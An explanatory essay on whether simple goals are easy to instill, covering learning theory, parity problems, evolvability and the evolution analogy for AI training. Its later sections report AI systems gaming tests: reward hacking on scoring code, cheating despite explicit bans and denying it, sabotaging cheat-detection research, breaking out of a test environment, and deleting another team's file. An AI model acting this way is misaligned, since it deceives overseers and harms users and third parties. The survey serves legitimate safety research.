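Training can miss the right goal even when naming it takes only two bits. In learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can achieve with limited data and computing time, description length limits how many examples a learner needs to identify a target. It has much less to do with how long the learner must search.

### How many examples a target needs

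Suppose a learner knows that the right rule belongs to a finite set H of candidates. It sees random examples, each with the right answer attached, and picks any candidate that fits them all. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the standard result, often called the Occam bound. If the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

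then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. Here |H| is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm.

In the proof, a candidate is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of examples. A bad candidate fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

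Complex targets are harder to learn in the sense that they require more data. Naming one of |H| candidates takes log₂|H| bits, and at ε = 0.01, each extra bit adds about 69 to the number of examples that guarantees success. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats this as close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* also gives a minimum number of examples needed, which grows with the variety of rules in the set.

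The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the old ones. In Servedio's example, an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest. The bound also assumes that the learner can find a hypothesis that fits the data, but Servedio notes that these "may be hard to come by." Trying every candidate always works in principle, but there may be far too many to try.

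### Ten hidden switches

Imagine a panel with 100 switches and a lamp. Ten of the switches control the lamp, which lights when an odd number of those ten are up. The other 90 do nothing. Computer scientists call this rule a parity function. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose 10 switches from 100, so naming the right set takes about 44 bits. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the bound is (30.5 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 3,500 examples.

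Even that is more than the learner needs. If someone sets the switches at random, any wrong set of ten predicts the lamp correctly only half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 51 examples, there is a 99 percent chance that only the right set remains.

Finding that set is much harder for a learner that works by improving its guesses. Suppose it has found nine of the ten switches and predicts the lamp from those nine. It is right whenever the tenth switch is down, which is half the time, no better than a guess that uses none of the right switches. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that, with random inputs, every wrong subset has zero correlation with the answer, so the learner's score can't improve until it has the whole set.

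Checking all 17.3 trillion sets of switches at a million per second would take about 200 days. If 20 of 200 switches control the lamp instead, the description grows from 44 bits to 90, and the Occam bound rises from about 3,500 examples to 6,700. But checking every set at the same speed would take about 51 trillion years.

A learner that looks at individual examples can avoid this search. For example, a panel with three switches might have its lamp on when only switches 1 and 2 are up, on when only 2 and 3 are up, and off when all three are up. The first and last cases differ only in switch 3, and the lamp changed, so switch 3 counts. Switch 2 then can't count, or the lamp would have been off in the second case. Switch 1 must count, because the lamp was on in the first case. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, does the same for larger panels. With 100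 switches, it almost always succeeds with about 110 random examples and takes roughly a million steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

This method fails if the lamp sometimes gives the wrong answer, because combining examples also combines their errors. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, describes a method for noisy parities that takes nearly exponential time, and says it is widely believed that no efficient method exists. Cryptographers have proposed codes that rely on variants of the problem being hard to solve.

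The same 44-bit target can therefore take a fraction of a second or most of a year to find, depending on how the learner searches. Targets of equal length can also differ greatly in difficulty for the same learner. Suppose only three of the 100 switches matter, and one lamp lights when an odd number of those three are up, while another lights when all three are up. Naming the three switches takes about 17 bits in either case. The table shows how often a learner predicts each lamp correctly if it applies the right kind of rule to the switches it has found so far.

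| Right switches found | Lamp needs all three up | Lamp needs an odd number up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

A learner that keeps whatever raises its score will soon solve the first problem, but on the second it gets no useful feedback until it has found the solution.

### Natural selection as a learner

Natural selection also keeps whatever raises a score. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant built a theory on this resemblance in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, an organism meets many situations, each a combination of conditions such as which proteins its cells are making. Each situation has a best response. The organism gains a point when its response matches the best one and loses a point when it doesn't, and its performance is the average. Mutation produces a limited number of variants in each generation. A variant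 that does noticeably better replaces the original. If there is none, a variant that does about equally well may replace it.

Selection in this model depends only on how well an organism did overall, not on which situations it handled well. Valiant calls a family of targets evolvable if this process can get close to any target in the family, from any starting point, with a population and a number of generations that grow only moderately as the number of conditions increases. With random inputs, rules of the "all of these" kind are evolvable if they don't involve negation, but parities aren't, whatever kinds of mutation are available. Valiant accepts that parities may look unnatural in biology, and says the theory predicts this.

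*A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) reports that when performance is the simple average above, evolution can reach the same families of targets as a learner that uses only correlational queries. In each query, the learner submits a guess and is told only roughly how well it correlates with the right answers. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to targets that change over time.

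A simplified version of a proof in Reyzin's survey shows why such a learner can't find parities. With random inputs, all 17.3 trillion parities in the switch example are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of any guess's correlations with them add up to at most 1. Suppose the learner can detect correlations of 0.01 or more. The square of 0.01 is 0.0001, so at most 10,000 parities can have a detectable correlation with any one guess. A guess that turns up no correlation therefore rules out at most 10,000 parities, and the learner may need about 1.7 billion guesses to rule out the rest.

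Measuring more precisely wouldn't avoid this. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 experiences. If every guess needs fresh ones, the total is 1.7 billion × 10,000, which is again 17 trillion.

Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, simulated Valiant's model with 5 to 50 inputs. "All of these" rules without negation evolved in about one generation, while performance on parities stayed flat with more than five inputs. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because a rule that requires ten inputs at once holds only about one time in 1,000, so a guess of "never" would already pass the test. Still, the theory does predict the flat performance on parities.

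Selection can fail to find other short rules too. According to *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011), Feldman showed that selection in this model can't reliably find even rules that add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold, if it has to succeed under every possible distribution of inputs.

Valiant lists four obstacles to evolving a mechanism. The first is that the mechanism may be too complex for the available experiences to determine, and this is the only one that is purely a matter of length. Two others concern the computing needed to find the mechanism. The last is the problem with parities, that no nearby variant does measurably better.

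### Gradient descent on parities

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its average error. Because gradient descent uses averages, it shares much of selection's difficulty with parities. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarizes results and conjectures on how many training steps gradient descent needs to learn a parity. For a parity of k inputs out of d, the number grows at least as fast as d^(k−1), so each extra hidden input multiplies it by about d. In the switch example, though, going from ten hidden switches to eleven would add only three bits to the description.

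Gradient descent can learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30, and with suitable settings every kind succeeded in at least a fifth of its trials. The error usually stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell suddenly. They found that the gradient was slightly different for the relevant inputs from the start, and that training slowly amplified this difference long before the error began to fall. No run finished unusually early, as some would have if training were a random search that ended in a lucky guess. So a flat score doesn't prove that a learner is making no progress. Even so, training time grew steeply with the number of relevant inputs.

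Parities are hard to learn even for networks that can represent them. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified relative of neural networks that can represent every parity. The researchers proved that, among settings with the smallest possible weights, there are no bad local minima, which are settings that are not the best but that no small change improves. They suggest that learning is hard because the error is almost perfectly flat in places. Near a half-learned parity of 20 inputs, for example, a step of size 0.1 would reduce the error by roughly 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. Furman and colleagues conclude that the tasks deep learning handles well must have some helpful property that parities lack.

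Rewarding intermediate steps can supply such a property. If someone rewarded the learner for finding the first hidden switch, then for predicting the parity of the first two, and so on up to ten, the learner would need at most 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 guesses. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a language-model architecture on parities in stages like these. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that such models can learn parities when their training includes the intermediate reasoning.

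How hard the target is to learn also depends on the inputs. Suppose each switch on the panel is down 90 percent of the time instead of half. A learner that has found nine of the ten hidden switches is right 90 percent of the time, because the tenth is usually down. With one switch it is right about 57 percent of the time, and with none about 55 percent. Each correct switch raises the score a little, so the learner can find the answer step by step, even though the target's description is the same as before.

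### Is a desire for fitness like a parity?

A motive to maximize fitness might be useless until all its parts are present: a concept of descendants, knowledge of what leads to them, the ability to plan far ahead, and a desire that ties these together. An animal with the desire but no idea how to satisfy it would gain nothing. If the motive worked this way, selection could not have built it up by favoring partial versions, just as it could not for a parity, however short the description.

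The comparison is loose, however, because most of the parts are useful separately. Knowledge of the world helps an animal find food, and planning helps it hunt. Valiant thinks evolution builds complex mechanisms this way, in stages that are each beneficial on their own and provide parts for the next. By the time humans had language and family trees, only the desire was missing, so selection no longer had to search through trillions of combinations.

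Even part of the desire can be useful, since someone who cares slightly more about having surviving grandchildren may have slightly more of them. In a parity problem, a learner that has found nine of the ten switches still scores no better than chance. If a stronger desire for descendants would have brought our ancestors little benefit, that was probably because lust and love of children already provided most of it. This plateau differs from a parity's because an animal with good proxies already reproduces well and has little left to gain.

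Valiant's theorems also concern whole families of targets as the number of inputs grows, so we can't use them to determine whether selection could have found one particular target, such as a desire for inclusive fitness. The parity example shows that a process guided by overall success can miss a very short target, but not that selection failed to instill that desire for the same reason. The lack of a sensory cue for having more grandchildren is a better explanation.

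### What one miss can show

If "simple" means short in a biologist's vocabulary, the human case is a counterexample to the claim that simple objectives are always easy to instill. Parities are another. But the small-target argument relies on a different claim, that complex objectives are harder to instill than simple ones when other things are equal. A single failure to instill a simple objective can't refute that claim, because it doesn't compare two targets that differ only in length.

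The miss could still change how plausible the claim is. Consider three theories, with invented numbers.

- On the first, length is nearly all that matters, and selection hits 90 percent of short targets.
- On the second, length doesn't matter, and selection hits half of all targets.
- On the third, selection is a poor optimizer that hits 10 percent of short targets and 1 percent of long ones.

If the theories start out equally likely, a miss on a simple target lowers the probability of the first to about 7 percent, leaves the second at 33 percent and raises the third to 60 percent. Under the third theory, complexity makes a target ten times harder to hit, so someone who learns that selection missed a simple target could reasonably become more confident that complex ones are harder.

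Better evidence would come from comparing how well the same process instills targets of different lengths under similar conditions. Selection did give people a love of their children and a taste for approval, neither of which has an obviously short definition. That suggests good cues mattered more than length. But these targets differ from fitness in both cues and length, and their lengths depend on the reference language, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

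Parities allow a cleaner test. If the rule and the search method stay the same, going from ten hidden switches to eleven multiplies the number of candidates by about eight. So a longer target is harder to hit than a shorter one of the same kind, but the structure of the rule can matter far more than its length when the targets are of different kinds.

### The "100 bits" argument

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir, argues from length directly. If a future that humans survive requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, he says, developers must hit a "trillion trillion trillionth" of the space of possible goals, and current methods might supply only a few of those bits. (His arithmetic is slightly off. One part in 2¹⁰⁰ is about a millionth of a trillionth of a trillionth, and his figure would take about 120 bits.)

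That fraction is the chance that a goal picked at random would be acceptable, but developers don't pick goals at random. By the Occam bound, about 7,400 examples are enough to find, among 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, one with at most 1 percent error, provided the learner can carry out the search. Developers have far more examples than that, but the search might be easy or impossible, depending on whether the learner gets feedback on partial progress. For example, a lock with 100 two-way switches has 2¹⁰⁰ settings. A thief needs at most 100 tries if the lock clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, but has almost no chance of opening it if it clicks only when every switch is right.

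The argument is stronger if the examples don't contain the missing information. Doomimir compares AI training to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays by training a text generator on the surviving ones. If the surviving plays don't determine the lost ones, no amount of searching will recover them. Arbital similarly warns that labeled examples might leave parts of human values ambiguous. If the examples leave 20 of Doomimir's 100 bits undetermined, about a million candidate goals fit the data equally well, and those goals might differ only in situations that never arose in training. The Occam bound doesn't limit errors in those situations, because it covers only situations like those in the examples.

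Doomimir's opponent, Simplicia, replies that the target may be easier to hit than he thinks, since a good approximation of a lost play would be worth a lot. Suppose an exact specification of human values takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, as in Arbital's example. If 2⁷⁹⁰⁰ of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible specifications would lead to an acceptable future, training has to supply only 100 bits, because any acceptable one will do. If Arbital is right that values are fragile, far fewer are acceptable, and training has to supply many more bits. We can't tell from the length of an exact specification whether Simplicia or Arbital is right.

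Description length would predict difficulty very well for a search that tries every program from the shortest upward and stops at the first that fits, because each extra bit in the answer would double the number of programs to try. Doomimir uses this search as an example, and guesses that if it found a program for modular arithmetic on numbers up to a googol, the program would also work on larger ones. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent works like this, though both seem to have some bias toward simple results.

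This bias is the best support for the small-target argument. Suppose two goals fit the training examples equally well, and the one developers want takes 20 more bits to describe. If each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, training is about a million times as likely to produce the simpler one. Adding examples in which the simpler goal gives the wrong answer would remove this disadvantage. So it is reasonable to expect a complex goal to be harder to instill than a simple one, other things being equal. But we can't work out how much harder from the length of its description alone, because that depends on which simpler goals the examples fail to rule out and on what counts as simple for the learner.

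## Which causes of the miss are present in AI training?

An objective's simplicity depends on the learner, and AI systems don't learn the way species evolve. Selection could change brains only through genes, and its feedback came roughly once per lifetime. Nobody was there to notice that squirrels were evolving to want nuts instead of descendants. If these limitations caused the miss, its relevance to AI depends on how many of them AI developers share.

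Developers train most language models in two stages. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to make it better at predicting the next word or part of a word in a text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as fixing a program.

### Genes, weights and bits

The human genome has about 3 billion letters of at most 2 bits each, so it can hold a little under a gigabyte. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) compares this with the information needed to list every connection in a human brain. There are about 10¹⁴ connections, and identifying each one's target among 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, so the list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. In a worm with 302 neurons and 7,000 connections, the genes can specify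 every connection, but human genes can only encode rules for growing a brain.

Those rules can still produce elaborate behavior. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents. The genome had plenty of room for a goal like fitness, since a 600-bit pointer would fill only a ten-millionth of it. The harder problem was that genes had to specify the brain's wiring before the brain had learned any concepts.

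Gradient descent doesn't have this problem, because it can change any weight at any time, including the weights that hold concepts the network has already learned. But *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* proposes that the bottleneck may have had advantages, because it favors simple circuits that an animal can reuse and adapt when its environment changes.

Selection is also slow. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit on how much information it can add to a population in one generation:

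information gained ≤ kNC.

Information here means how far selection has shifted the odds of outcomes from what they would be by chance. N is the population size, k is the number of parents per offspring that selection acts on, and C measures in bits how unequally individuals reproduce. If half the animals leave 20 percent more young than average and half leave 20 percent fewer, C is about 0.03. For 10,000 animals with two parents each, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.

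At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because strong selection is less efficient and changing conditions can undo earlier gains. Whatever part selection did specify also had to cover everything from immune defenses to the shape of the foot.

For a rough comparison with AI training, suppose a model is missing 2 bits of information about each piece of text it tries to predict, and each training step uses a million pieces. Each step then provides 2 million bits, though the model will absorb only some of them. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit per attempt, even if the attempt took hours. A step with 1,000 attempts therefore provides at most 1,000 bits, which is not far from the limit for a generation of natural selection.

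| | Natural selection | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Frequencies of alleles, which affect how brains grow | The network's weights | The network's weights |
| Density and delay of feedback | One count of descendants per lifetime, complete only at the end | A result for every piece of text, immediately | Often one score at the end of a long attempt |
| Information per step | At most 600 bits per generation in the example | Up to 2 million bits in the example | At most one bit per pass-or-fail attempt |
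| Correcting errors during a lifetime | None by selection; the animal learns from inborn rewards | Developers can stop, test the model and change the text | Developers can stop, test the model and change the tasks or scores |
| Foresight | None | Developers choose the text but can't fully predict what the model will learn from it | Developers choose the tasks and scores but may overlook ways to cheat |

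Pretraining therefore shares few of natural selection's limitations. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights directly and under human direction, but its feedback can be almost as sparse as natural selection's.

### The case that the miss does not carry over

Pope argues that selection failed to instill fitness as a goal because it works at two levels. Genes build reward circuits, such as those that make sugar pleasant, and the brain then learns from those rewards for decades without further intervention from selection. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. In that time, selection changes the mix of genes once, and only slightly. Pope thinks it was easy to predict that brains trained this way would not care about fitness.

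Pope thinks an AI would miss its training objective for the same reasons humans missed inclusive fitness only if its developers made three strange choices. They would have to build a learner whose reward signal leaves out what they want, put billions of times more optimization into that learner than into the process that designs it, and then let it run unsupervised. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because they have land mines for hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn almost nothing from the explosions.

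Pope also rejects the idea that evolution "trained" humans in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" them in the modern one. A person born today learns from scratch in today's surroundings, so ancestral and modern humans are products of separate training runs on different data. This describes individual learning well, but modern people inherit drives that selection shaped in the ancestral environment, so the idea of training followed by deployment is still reasonable at the level of the genome.

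Alex Turner objected to Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that human evolution is the only known case of its kind. Turner counts each of the billions of people who have grown up as another case, because inborn rewards shape what a child comes to value as an adult. Brains and neural networks both learn through many small changes to their connections, so childhood resembles AI training more than evolution does.

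Turner also describes a loss function as a tool for shaping how a network thinks, and denies that it expresses a goal. Similarly, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, although the trainer ultimately wants it to stand.

The comparison with childhood isn't entirely reassuring, because Turner thinks people's values don't match their reward systems either. Many people would refuse to spend their lives attached to a machine that kept their reward circuits firing. So we shouldn't expect a learner to want the reward itself, but we might still be able to predict what it will want. Children from very different homes nearly all come to care about their friends and families, which suggests that the values people learn are fairly consistent.

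In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia emphasizes how much feedback AI systems get. Natural selection's only feedback was allele frequencies, which many combinations of drives could raise. Developers train a model on billions of examples of the output they expect for a given input, which leaves far fewer ways for a model with strange motives to succeed. Simplicia guesses that the simplest program that predicts text from the web is just a text predictor, not an agent that tries to make its text easier to predict.

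Simplicia is also fairly relaxed about reinforcement learning, partly because developers often penalize a model for departing from its pretrained behavior. The penalty is usually a version of the measure Hledík and colleagues use for selection. If the pretrained model would give a certain reply once in 2⁴⁰ tries, training it to give that reply every time incurs a penalty of 40 bits. The penalty therefore discourages bizarre ways of pleasing a grader. Simplicia thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning is safe if most of a model's abilities come from imitating people, so her argument gets weaker as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Doomimir adds that the results look good to her because developers trained the model to look good to people.

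### Replies from Mowshowitz, Kulveit and Gao

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope that AI systems could acquire the wrong goals in many ways that don't involve those three choices. Pope answered that the list covered only a sharp left turn with the same causes as the human one. Mowshowitz also doubted that it helps to call modern humans a new training run. He argued that if goals depend so much on the details of training, each new AI system, trained on new data by new methods, could turn out differently. Pope found this objection baffling, because developers control the details of training.

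The most useful disagreement between Mowshowitz and Pope is about an imaginary history in which humans consciously tried to spread their genes. Mowshowitz says we would take that history as good news about AI, so we must take the actual history as bad news. Pope thinks such a history is close to impossible, so we learn very little from its absence.

Both points are valid, and invented numbers can show how they fit together. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that training minds by their results generally gives them goals other than the training objective, and that if it does, the human miss was certain. If you think the miss had an even chance of happening otherwise, learning about it should raise your estimate from 30 percent to about 46 percent. If you agree with Pope that it would almost certainly have happened anyway, your estimate should stay at about 30 percent.

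Pope is clearly right about squirrels, but humans could count their grandchildren, so it is less obvious that they were bound to end up without a strong desire for more. The human case should therefore count as weak evidence about AI.

Jan Kulveit's *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's assumption that nearly everything an animal learned was lost at its death until human culture began to preserve some of it. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which might let a great deal of learned behavior pass between generations. Kulveit concludes that we don't know enough about how culture arose to rule out a similar jump in AI.

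This objection matters more for sudden gains in ability than for the miss. A beaver that inherits a dam doesn't inherit any correction to its drives, and selection can still change those drives only once per generation. Kulveit considers genes and brains a reasonable analogy for a training process and a learner with its own goals, but adds that evolution kept the brains of every species except humans mostly aligned.

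Leo Gao's reply is the most relevant to current AI agents. Gao accepts that selection is unlike supervised learning, where each example has a fixed right answer, but argues that it closely resembles reinforcement learning, especially with several agents, because the best action depends on what the others are doing. Zador also describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm, with the number of offspring as its signal. Gao suspects that even AlphaGo has many separate drives suited to different situations in Go, rather than an abstract desire to win. Sotala also expects separate drives, but with each one shaped toward winning.

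Gao also argues that an old drive can produce very unfamiliar behavior once people have new abilities. Humans have always feared disease, but nobody watching them 10,000 years ago would have seen any sign of a drive to eradicate smallpox. Sotala replies that people of that time would have understood the project and perhaps cheered for the doctors. Sotala thinks we would generally be happy with the results if AI systems changed only in this way.

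If Gao is right about reinforcement learning, Simplicia's argument from dense feedback covers only part of AI training. It explains why pretraining produces a good predictor of text but is much less reassuring about an agent that learns from one score at the end of a long task.

### Breeding people to value fitness

In 2024 Matthew Barnett proposed a thought experiment in which someone deliberately breeds humans to value inclusive fitness. It helps separate the problems caused by natural selection's lack of foresight from those that even a careful breeder would have.

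A breeder who only counted grandchildren would get much the same result as natural selection, because people who love sex and children would do well. But a breeder could set tests that our ancestors never faced. She could teach everyone about genes in childhood, offer them contraceptives and access to a sperm bank, and breed from those who still chose to have the most descendants. Suppose she scores each person on that choice, 20 percent of the variation in scores is heritable, and she breeds from the top tenth. The average score would then rise by about 0.35 standard deviations per generation. If heritability stayed the same, after ten generations, or roughly 250 years, an average person would score as high as only one person in 4,300 did at the start.

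Foresight would therefore remove two of selection's problems. People would have the concept of fitness when their motives formed, and the breeder could tell a desire for descendants from a desire for sex. But she would still have to work through genes and wait a generation for each result. She also couldn't see motives directly, so people who wanted to please her or who loved winning would pass the same tests as people who valued their genes.

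Real breeders have had mixed results. In one of Doomimir's examples, experimenters selected insects for small populations. They might have hoped for insects that bred less, but they got insects that ate one another's larvae. Breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbors lay fewer. Simplicia replies that dogs did become loyal, and that someone who thought carefully about the selection pressure could have predicted the other results. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir got calmer, more productive hens by breeding from the best cages instead of the best individuals.

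Like the breeder, AI developers can plan ahead, but they don't have to wait through slow generations or depend on genes. They also have difficulty seeing motives, as she does, although they can look inside a network for clues. How much foresight helps them depends on whether they think of the right tests and whether the AI would behave differently outside those tests.

### Wrong goals in simple games

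Researchers first produced a similar miss in small neural networks that played video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a 10-point reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but seems to pursue something other than the reward.

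The reward in CoinRun was correct, since only the coin earned points. CoinRun is therefore an example of a wrong goal, at least in the loose sense that such a small network has goals. Running right and getting the coin earned the same score in training, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this with the human case.

The test needs careful scoring because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the moved coin about 59 percent of the time, and a baseline agent got it 55.5 percent of the time.

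The mistake was also easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did far better when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough. The 2023 experiment corrected the goal by letting an agent keep learning on the new levels without any information about rewards there. Natural selection couldn't have made corrections like the first two, because it had no way to introduce contraceptives to a few of our ancestors and select on how they responded.

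In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, but only opening chests earned points. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The reward was again correct, but the agents had learned the wrong goal. This is perhaps a better parallel to human drives than CoinRun, because keys helped agents get the reward, as food helps people have descendants.

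A third game is harder to classify. Researchers trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. They reported that the agents chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Training had not determined whether color or shape mattered, so this shows a wrong goal or a bad reward only if the researchers had intended the agents to follow one or the other.

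### Reward hacking in language models

Recent research has concentrated on reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks while violating its intent, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it. Human inspectors and AI judges can both miss it, so Efroni plants detectable ways to cheat in ordinary computing tasks and counts how often agents use them.

In one respect, reward hacking is the opposite of the human miss. Most people ignore the quantity that selection favored, but an agent that tampers with a test to raise its score may have adopted the quantity it was scored on as its goal, like the sperm donor with 550 children. In that case the fault is in the reward, which reinforced something developers didn't want. But the cheating alone doesn't usually show whether an agent wants a high score, wants to finish quickly or is following a habit.

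In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 30 percent of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, where it could see the scoring code. On a larger set of tasks, it cheated in less than 1 percent. When METR asked o3 whether users wanted this kind of cheating, it said no all ten times. So the scoring was faulty, and misunderstanding what users wanted doesn't explain the cheating. The results don't show whether o3 had a wrong goal beyond getting a high score.

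*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. Each task asked for a hidden string of text, and the score depended only on finding it. With the basic instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33 percent to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and warnings made four models cheat more.

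The basic test mostly shows bad scoring. The cheating that continued after a clear ban is better evidence of a wrong goal, because those models put passing the task ahead of an explicit instruction. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar test by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Their denials make an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but don't show whether the cheating came from a bad reward or a wrong goal.

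Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was taking a test of its "ability to play chess" against the best chess programs. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games, won 19, and never disclosed the program in its final answers. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what Astra could work out by its own reasoning. Astra did not use the program in any of five new attempts, and lost. Five attempts is a small sample, but if Astra had still been using the program half the time, the chance of it not using the program in any of the five would have been only 3 percent. The chess result therefore doesn't show a wrong goal or a bad reward, though Astra should have disclosed the help.

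Cheating also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When agents knew only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 percent did, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem (70 percent, compared with 32 percent for the others).

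The first-round cheating fits a badly specified reward, since the instructions promised acceptance for passing the tests. The spread of cheating from agent to agent isn't clear evidence of either fault. Imitation seems to explain it better than a fixed desire for high scores, which wouldn't account for agents copying rejected cheats.

Bad rewards can also produce wrong goals. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began misbehaving in ways nobody had rewarded. Asked to help with research on detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. The reward was faulty in both versions, so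 it can't explain the difference. Whether cheating was allowed seems to have taught the model something about what kind of agent it was.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. It also mentions a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A desire to pass the test would be enough to explain the break-in, so it is mainly evidence of how much damage an agent can do when pursuing a badly specified score.

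Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the tracker counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

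| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tracker measures behavior, so its percentages can't distinguish cheating caused by wrong goals from cheating caused by bad rewards. Deleting the other team's file, for example, could result from either, or from carelessness. But the rates differ enormously, even between models from the same developer, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training AI systems by their scores. Developers can evidently reduce it deliberately, which natural selection could never have done. A low rate is weaker evidence of good goals, because the model could instead have learned which kinds of cheating its developers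 look for.
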